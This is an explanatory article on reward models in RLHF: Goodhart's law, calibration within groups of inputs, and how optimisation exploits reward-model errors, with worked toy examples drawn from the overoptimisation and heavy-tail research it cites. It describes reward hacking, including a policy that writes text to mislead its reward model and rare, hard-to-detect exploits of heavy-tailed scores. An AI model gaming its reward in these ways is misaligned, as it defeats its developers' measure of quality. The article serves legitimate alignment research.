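# Reward models that misscore some groups of inputs, and how optimisation exploits the error

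## Reward models, Goodhart's law and calibration within groups

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it to train a language model, pick the best of several candidate answers, or filter data when asking people would be too slow or expensive. The true reward is the quality the designers care about, and the proxy reward is the reward model's score, which stands in for it.

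True and proxy reward can agree well on average but diverge on particular kinds of input. A reward model may score long answers too highly, or score answers to medical questions on a different scale from answers to coding questions. Group-wise miscalibration means that the gap between score and true quality differs between identifiable groups of inputs, whatever the average error. This matters because training moves a language model towards outputs that score highly, even when those scores are wrong.

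### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Most reward models for language models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of a larger set of training methods. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and use RLHF for tone, helpfulness and other qualities that are hard to specify. RLHF starts from a language model already fine-tuned on good example answers, and it has three steps.

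The first step is to collect comparisons. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparing responses is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. In their example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer. It was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these properties led the rater to choose it.

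Next, developers fit the reward model. They usually take a language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to the raters' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

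$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training then looks for the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

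$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response that the rater chose, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. If the chosen response leads by two points the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss; if it trails by two points it adds about 2.13. Only differences between two responses to the same prompt enter the formula, so a prompt offset, an amount added equally to the scores of all responses to one prompt, leaves the loss exactly as it was.

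The last step is optimisation. The language model in training is now called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, given its parameters $\theta$. Developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

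The left-hand term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses to the training prompts. The other term, the KL penalty, compares the policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from which training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the policy often produces text that the reference policy would rarely produce. A larger weight $\beta$ penalises this divergence more heavily. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the penalty.

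This objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the score, and any error in the score sits inside that exponential, which is how small differences between groups can grow large.

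In practice developers approximate the solution with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the policy in many small steps. An alternative, best-of-n, avoids the compute needed for training by leaving the policy unchanged. Developers sample $n$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

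"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is the popular form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once authorities relied on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that people file under this one name, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, carry the four over to reward models, with answer length as a recurring example.

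- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy is true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The top-scoring answer out of a hundred is partly the best one and partly the one that the reward model happened to overscore.
- Extremal Goodhart: hard selection leads into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps anyone.
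- Causal Goodhart: proxy and goal are correlated for some reason other than the proxy producing the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, and a policy can add length without adding information.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different goals works on the measure deliberately. A sufficiently capable policy could write text designed to mislead the reward model.

The regressional case allows an exact calculation. Suppose the proxy $\hat{X}$ is the sum of true quality $X$ and independent noise $Z$, both with normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

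$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise in the proxy score has the same variance as quality, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. The score overstates how much better the answer is, but a higher score always goes with higher expected quality.

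Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can discount the score. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate but does not recover the quality lost by selecting on a noisy score. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp and may not be detectable in data from ordinary responses.

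In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, under which further optimisation of a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, under which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails favour the strong form. This suggests that a few enormous overscores by a reward model can be worse than many small ones, even if they barely change the average error.

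### Measuring overoptimisation

Before 2022, researchers had often seen a policy get worse as its proxy reward improved, but they had rarely measured this carefully because each measurement needs many new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all then at OpenAI, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold score along the way. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

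The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked and then fell. This is overoptimisation: optimising the proxy so far that the true reward falls while the proxy reward still rises. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d).$$

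The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted (these $\beta$s are unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which it decays. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$, and at twice that distance all the gain is gone.

The researchers found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. The one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

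Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Their results looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score.

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. With the policy and the data fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size, and $\beta$ shrank for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for all sizes. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart and interpret its decline as growing robustness. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less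 from optimisation and overoptimised by about the same amount.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and Lambert states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance.

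The main limitation is that the "truth" was itself a model, so the experiment captures the gap between the proxy and gold models but not the gap between the gold model and human intent. Gao and colleagues also concede that reward models may share errors, in which case results from judging one by another might not carry over to real raters. In an example from their appendix, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge, 0.55, although most people would prefer the sponge. The example also shows how much a single prompt can depart from the smooth average curve.

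Some support comes from real preference data. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a language model against one reward model, its gains stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This resembles the earlier pattern, and this time both reward models were trained on human choices, but the results were again measured with a reward model.

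### What calibration means for a reward model

After their experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxy scores so that the implied probabilities better matched those of the gold model. They note that this does not affect best-of-n. Multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot change which response scores highest, so a reward model can become better calibrated overall while remaining just as exploitable by best-of-n.

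*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) gives the standard definition of calibration for yes-or-no outcomes. A rain forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast value. A reward model needs two versions of this definition.

For pairwise probabilities, let $f = \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ be the probability that the reward model implies, and let $Y$ be 1 if the rater picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The reward model is calibrated if

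$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f = \gamma] = \gamma \quad \text{for every value } \gamma \text{ that } f \text{ takes.}$$

For absolute scores the condition concerns the level of the score. Writing $r^*(x,y)$ for the true reward, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y) \mid r(x,y) = s] = s \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

Checking this requires a measure of true quality, such as expert grades, that uses the same scale for all prompts, and comparisons within a prompt do not provide one. Calibration within a group means the same equation holds when the average is taken over that group alone.

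A reward model can be highly accurate without being calibrated within each group. For example, a model might put the better response first in every pair, on questions where all raters agree. If it gives the better response a lead of 5 points on coding prompts, the implied probability is 99%. If the lead is only 0.4 points on medical prompts, the implied probability is 60%. Accuracy is perfect in both groups, but the probabilities on medical prompts are 40 percentage points too low. Absolute scores can also be wrong without affecting accuracy. Adding 2 points to every answer to a medical question leaves the order of every pair unchanged, but a score of 3 no longer means the same thing for medicine as it does for code.

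A reward model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated within groups. Suppose half the pairs are coding prompts and half are medical, and in every pair the model predicts a 70% chance that raters will prefer its higher-scored response. Raters agree with it in 90% of the coding pairs and 50% of the medical ones. Overall they agree 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but it is off by 20 percentage points in each half, and its medical rankings are no better than chance. The same can happen with absolute scores. If long and short answers are equally common at every score, and long answers are scored half a point too high and short ones half a point too low, the errors cancel at every score even though both groups are misscored.

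Derr and colleagues also describe a looser criterion, under which average predictions need only match average outcomes within each subgroup. A reward model could meet this criterion for long answers while scoring its top-ranked long answers too high and the rest too low. Best-of-n would then select from the overscored answers.

### Groups of prompts, responses and raters

A group of prompts is a kind of request, such as questions about medication or requests for recipes. If a reward model scores every answer about medication 2 points too high, the ranking of answers to each question stays the same, so best-of-n still picks the same answer. The error causes problems when someone compares scores between prompts, for instance by keeping only the examples that score above a fixed threshold.

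A response group is one kind of answer, such as answers in bullet points rather than plain paragraphs. Response-group bias is the amount by which a reward model overscores or underscores one kind of response relative to other responses to the same prompt. This bias changes how the responses rank. A mediocre answer in bullet points can outscore a good one in paragraphs, and a policy trained on those scores will learn to write bullet points.

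Raters also fall into groups, such as experienced cooks who want a recipe in three lines and beginners who want every step. Liu and colleagues stress that human feedback is noisy, subjective and varies between the people who give it, while the reward model gives each response only one score. If half the raters always choose the short recipe and half always choose the long one, the fitted scores are equal. The implied probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated for the pool but wrong for every person in it. Unlike the other two kinds of error, this one may have no single true reward to correct towards, and whoever builds the reward model has to decide whose judgement it should represent.

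## How errors that differ between groups become optimisation failures

The optimal policy from the previous section multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its score. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives that policy in a few lines of calculus. Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. The KL-penalised objective is at its maximum when, for every response $y$,

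$$r(y) - \beta\Big(1 + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big) + \eta = 0,$$

where the constant $\eta$ keeps the total probability at one. Only the score and the logarithm vary from response to response, so the logarithm must equal $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. For any two responses this gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

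If the reward model gets the gap between two responses' scores wrong by one point, the odds of producing one rather than the other are wrong by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The damage also depends on the form of the error. A simple model of the score in group $g$ is

$$r = a_g\, r^* + b_g + e_g,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $e_g$ is random error that averages zero. Groups can differ in four ways:

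- Offset ($b_g$): the reward model adds a fixed amount to every score in the group.
- Scale ($a_g$): it stretches or compresses the differences between scores.
- Noise variance: the random error $e_g$ is more spread out in some groups than in others.
- Tail weight: extreme values of $e_g$ are more common in some groups, which can happen even if the variances are equal.

The examples below assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training only gets near it, but the direction of the effects should be the same.

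### Offset between kinds of response

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in paragraphs 90% of the time and in bullet points the other 10%. The true reward is 0 for paragraphs and −0.5 for bullet points. The reward model scores paragraphs 0.1 too low and bullet points 0.9 too high, so it gives them −0.1 and 0.4. Its average error over the reference policy's responses is $0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$.

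The bullet points now lead by half a point, and the optimal policy multiplies their odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of bullet points | Proxy reward | True reward | Share with a correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.02 | −0.12 | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 0.13 | −0.23 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.37 | −0.47 | 0.07% |

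At every step, the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the average error has gone from zero to 0.84, although the reward model hasn't changed. The errors cancelled only in the reference policy's mix of nine paragraph answers to one bulleted answer, and optimisation changed that mix.

Best-of-n has the same problem. It returns bullet points whenever at least one candidate has them, which happens 34% of the time with 4 samples and 81% with 16.

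The outcome depends on how the difference between the two errors, here one point, compares with the true difference in quality, here half a point. If the reward model had overscored bullet points by only 0.4 relative to paragraphs, they would still have scored lower. Their share would have fallen from 10% to 6.9% at a $\beta$ of 0.25, whereas a correct reward would have cut it to 1.5%. If the reward model had overscored both kinds of answer by 0.9, the errors would have cancelled.

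### Scale between groups of prompts

If the reward model multiplies every score on a prompt by a factor $a$, the exponent becomes $a\,r^*/\beta$, the same as for a correct reward with a penalty weight of $\beta/a$. So if $a$ differs between groups, developers who set one $\beta$ for all prompts are in effect setting a different one for each group.

Suppose that on every prompt the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, and that $\beta$ is 1. The exponential then shifts the distribution to the right by $a$ without changing its shape, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is $a^2/2$. This is 2 nats when $a = 2$ and 0.125 nats, a sixteenth as much, when $a = 0.5$.

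The reward model ranks every response correctly in this example, so best-of-n would be unaffected, but the policy still ends up worse than it should be. Its average true reward is 2 on the stretched prompts and 0.5 on the compressed ones, or 1.25 overall. Spreading the same total KL divergence evenly across the prompts would have given 1.46. If the penalty reflects a real downside of moving away from the reference policy, the net gain on the stretched prompts is zero, because the penalty for 2 nats of divergence cancels the 2 points of true reward. With the correct scale, the net gain would be 0.5.

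Even a well-trained reward model can score different groups of prompts on different scales. The Bradley-Terry formula sets the gap between two answers' scores by how often raters prefer one to the other. If raters pick the better answer 88% of the time on coding prompts, the fitted gap is 2 points. If they pick it only 62% of the time on medical prompts, the gap is 0.5, even if the difference in quality is the same. Both gaps correctly predict how often raters pick the better answer. The difference in scale is an error only if the designers want equal differences in quality to have equal weight.

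A stretched scale also makes other errors worse. In the bullet-point example, doubling all the scores at a $\beta$ of 0.5 has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to 0.25, and bullet points appear in 45% of answers instead of 23%. If the scale differs between kinds of response to the same prompt, the rankings can also reverse. A bulleted answer with a true reward of 0.6 and a doubled score of 1.2 outranks a paragraph answer with a correct score of 1.

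### Noise variance and shrinkage by group

Regressional Goodhart is closely related to what decision analysts call the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. When the noise differs between groups, the shortfall differs too, and the option with the highest estimate may not be the best choice given the evidence.

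Consider a developer who filters a pool of answers by score, half of them about coding and half about medicine. True quality follows a standard normal distribution in both halves. The errors are independent of quality and have a standard deviation of 0.5 for coding and 2 for medicine. The regression formula for normal noise from the previous section, applied to each group separately, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = s,\, g] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma_g^2},$$

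with $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation of the error in group $g$. A score of 3 implies an expected quality of 2.4 for a coding answer and 0.6 for a medical one. A coding answer with a score of only 1 has an expected quality of 0.8, so it is a better bet than the medical answer with a score of 3.

With a fixed cut-off of 3, about 96% of the answers that pass would be medical, because about 9% of the medical answers score above 3, compared with 0.36% of the coding answers. The medical answers' high scores are mostly noise, so the answers that pass have an average score of about 4 but an average true quality of about 0.9.

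Shrinkage by group means replacing each score with the expected quality that the formula gives for its group. To keep the same number of answers, the developer now sets the cut-off at 1.2 on the shrunken scale. About 96% of the answers that pass are about coding, and their average true quality is about 1.6. This is nearly twice the benefit that the same reward model gave without shrinkage. The developer needs to know how noisy the scores are in each group, and must accept that filtering will remove most medical answers because the reward model's scores don't separate the good ones from the bad.

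The effect on a trained policy is different. Gans splits the score into a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and shows that the spurious part adds a factor to the exponential tilt. With the score written as true reward plus an error $e$, his result for the average true reward of the optimal policy becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[r^*\,e^{r^*/\beta}\,m(r^*)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\,m(r^*)\big]}, \qquad m(v) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(e/\beta) \mid r^* = v\big].$$

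The factor $m(v)$ is the extra weight that the policy gives to responses of true quality $v$ because of errors in their scores. If the error is independent of quality, $m$ is the same for every $v$ and cancels. Such error therefore does not reduce the true reward at a fixed $\beta$, provided $m$ is finite.

Noise does increase the KL divergence. With the normal distributions above and a $\beta$ of 1, the policy gains one point of true quality on both coding and medical prompts, but moves 0.625 nats from its starting point on coding prompts and 2.5 nats on medical ones. If developers instead stop training at 2 nats for each group, coding answers gain 1.79 points and medical answers 0.89. Noise therefore moves the policy further from its starting point when developers fix $\beta$, and reduces the gain in quality when they fix the KL divergence.

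Noise can also act like an offset. Suppose the two noise levels apply to two kinds of response to the same prompt, equally good and equally common under the reference policy. With normal error, $m$ equals $\exp(\sigma_g^2/2\beta^2)$, so the policy favours the noisier kind. Its share rises from 50% to 87% at a $\beta$ of 1 and to 99.9% at a $\beta$ of 0.5. The reward model has no average bias towards either kind, but its largest overscores are in the noisier one. The shift is harmless if the two kinds are equally good, but the policy may still move towards the noisier kind when it is somewhat worse.

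### Heavy tails

For some errors, $m$ is infinite. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

With such an error, $\exp(e/\beta)$ has an infinite average for every $\beta$ and the optimisation problem has no solution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

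Their proof constructs such a policy, which behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ above 1. If the new policy produces responses scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, the average score rises by about 15 points, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces responses scoring above 100,000 one time in ten thousand, the average again rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$, the same construction would add about 10 points at a KL divergence of about 10 nats for either threshold.

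Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward has a light tail, it can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward stays where it started. The name overstates the outcome a little, since these policies are no worse than the reference policy. However, they would be hard to detect because almost every response looks normal.

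If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues find the same split when they replace the KL penalty with a cut-off and consider only responses that score above it, so the problem does not come from KL divergence alone. With normal distributions, a very high score most likely comes from a good response combined with a large error. With heavy-tailed error, it most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. As the cut-off rises, the average true reward of the responses above it then returns to that of unselected responses, provided that the tail of the true reward is sufficiently lighter than that of the error.

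The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't establish that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed $\beta$ would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence. They argue that once the average score is large, a policy at the cap gains more score by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. This argument is based on a toy model rather than a proof, and a bounded reward would rule out the problem.

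The researchers tested whether two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. If a policy used the best sequence 1% of the time, it would gain about 0.02 points while adding 13 nats of KL divergence.

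This is decent evidence that heavy tails weren't a problem for these two models on typical text, but weaker evidence about particular groups of responses. If 1% of responses belong to a group with heavy-tailed error, the whole distribution has a heavy tail, because its tail is at least a hundredth as large as the group's. A sample of 16,000 would contain only about 160 responses from that group, and might well miss the extreme ones. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

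### Error that depends on quality

The favourable results for light-tailed error require the error to be independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems false in practice, and they show by example that weaker conditions are not enough. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores everything perfectly except items of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it adds normal error with mean zero and variance 4. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of quality.

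If we keep only items that score above 4, about one item in 30,000 passes because it really is that good, while about one in 55 passes because it is middling and had a large error. The items that pass have an average quality of 0.32, compared with 0.98 if the same noise had affected all items equally. With a cut-off of 10, the averages are 0.57 and 2.09. Making the reward model more accurate on the best and worst items has made selection worse, because excellent items no longer get large errors that raise their scores and middling ones still do.

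In Kwa and colleagues' example, the average quality of the items that pass tends to 1 as the cut-off rises, not to zero as they state. Among the middling items, those near the upper edge of the noisy band need slightly smaller errors to pass, and this advantage grows with the cut-off. The benefit of selection is therefore capped rather than lost, whereas with independent error it would grow without limit. The outcome depends on how good the noisiest group is, so a small change to the example can remove the benefit entirely. If the noisy band runs from −1 to 0, the limit is zero, and if it runs from −2 to −1, the limit is −1 and strict selection is worse than choosing at random.

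Dependence between error and true reward may also explain why true reward peaked and then fell in OpenAI's overoptimisation experiments. With light-tailed error that is independent of true reward, true reward should keep rising, and the open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They concede that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails.

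El-Mhamdi and Hoang had also assumed independence in their work on weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, drop the assumption. Let the true goal have variance $a$, the error variance $b$, and the two together covariance $c$. If goal and error are jointly normal, each extra point on the measure raises the expected goal by

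$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

When $c = 0$, this is the shrinkage factor for independent noise. With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, a covariance of $c = -0.5$ lowers the factor from 0.2 to 0.125, so optimisation still helps. The factor turns negative only if $c$ is below $-a$, when the reward model overscores bad responses so strongly that the error outweighs the real differences in quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example with heavy-tailed error in which optimising the measure harms the goal. The harm sets in faster when the tail is less heavy, so a less heavy tail isn't safer in this example, though that may not hold in general. Their result for normal distributions is reassuring but narrow, because joint normality requires the error to have the same spread at every level of quality. The noisy middle band violates this requirement, as does any reward model that is noisier on some kinds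 of response than on others if those kinds also differ in quality.

### Errors on common and rare outputs

An error can sit on a response that the reference policy gives all the time or on one that it almost never gives. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the two cases in a model small enough to calculate exactly. It has five possible outputs and two proxies:

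| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy with rare errors | Proxy with a common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference policy has a true reward of 0.31. When errors are rare, optimisation helps at first because it moves probability from the useless output a to the good output c. The true reward of the KL-penalised policy rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at $\beta = 0.05$. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 with 8 samples. It falls to 0.29 with 100 samples, slightly worse than no selection, and approaches 0.10, the true reward of output e, as the number of samples grows further.

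With the common error, optimisation produces no early gain in true reward. The reward model gives its highest score to the useless output that the reference policy already produces half the time, so even best-of-2 cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

The common error is also easier to find. On the reference policy's own responses, the proxy with the common error has an average error of 0.44, which almost any test would reveal, while the proxy with rare errors has an average error of less than 0.01. A developer who tested both proxies on these responses would rightly reject the first, and might then optimise much too hard against the second.

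Wahi also tries a restricted optimiser that can move the distribution in only one direction and by a limited amount. It ends at a true reward of 0.60 under the proxy with rare errors, because it can't concentrate on output e, but at 0.04 under the proxy with the common error. Limiting how far an optimiser can move therefore helps against errors far from the starting distribution, but not against one close to it. These results are calculated from invented numbers, not measured on a language model.

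Gans gives a similar example with a rare exploit. Two ordinary responses have a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its score to 0.64, just above the best response's score of 0.62. Score and acceptability are positively correlated under the reference policy, so the reward model looks useful. As the penalty $\beta$ is reduced, mean acceptability rises from 0.743 under the reference policy to about 0.86 at a $\beta$ of 0.035. It then falls towards 0.4 as $\beta$ approaches zero and the policy produces the third response almost every time. A lead of 0.02 points is enough to cause this fall, though only when the penalty is very small.

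### When optimisation still helps

A reward model can be useful without being well calibrated. Gans proves that if the score equals true acceptability, the optimal policy is at least as likely as the reference policy to exceed any given level of acceptability, whatever the penalty weight. His argument uses only the fact that better responses get larger weights, so it also holds for any score that ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, however distorted its scale.

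If the ranking is imperfect, the effect of a little more optimisation depends on a covariance. Differentiating the average true reward of the optimal policy with respect to $1/\beta$ gives, for each prompt,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r^*, r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r^*, e).$$

Lowering the penalty slightly improves the true reward as long as true and proxy reward have a positive covariance among the responses that the policy currently produces. The covariance among the reference policy's responses determines only whether the first step helps. In Wahi's example, this initial covariance is positive for the proxy with rare errors and negative for the proxy with the common error, so only the first proxy gives an early gain. When early stopping works, it does so by stopping optimisation before the covariance turns negative.

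Wahi shows that if all errors lie in an interval of width $M$, the average overscore can grow by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ from its starting value. In the bullet-point example, $M$ is 1 and the KL divergence at a $\beta$ of 0.25 is 0.41 nats, so the limit is 0.45. The actual growth is 0.35, so the bound is fairly tight there. The bound doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves, and it is useful only if someone knows how large the worst errors are.

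Covariance can also be split by group into two parts that add up to the total: the average covariance within groups and the covariance between the groups' averages. An offset between groups affects only the second part. In the bullet-point example, all answers in the same format were equally good, so selecting among them could not improve quality, and optimisation did harm from the start.

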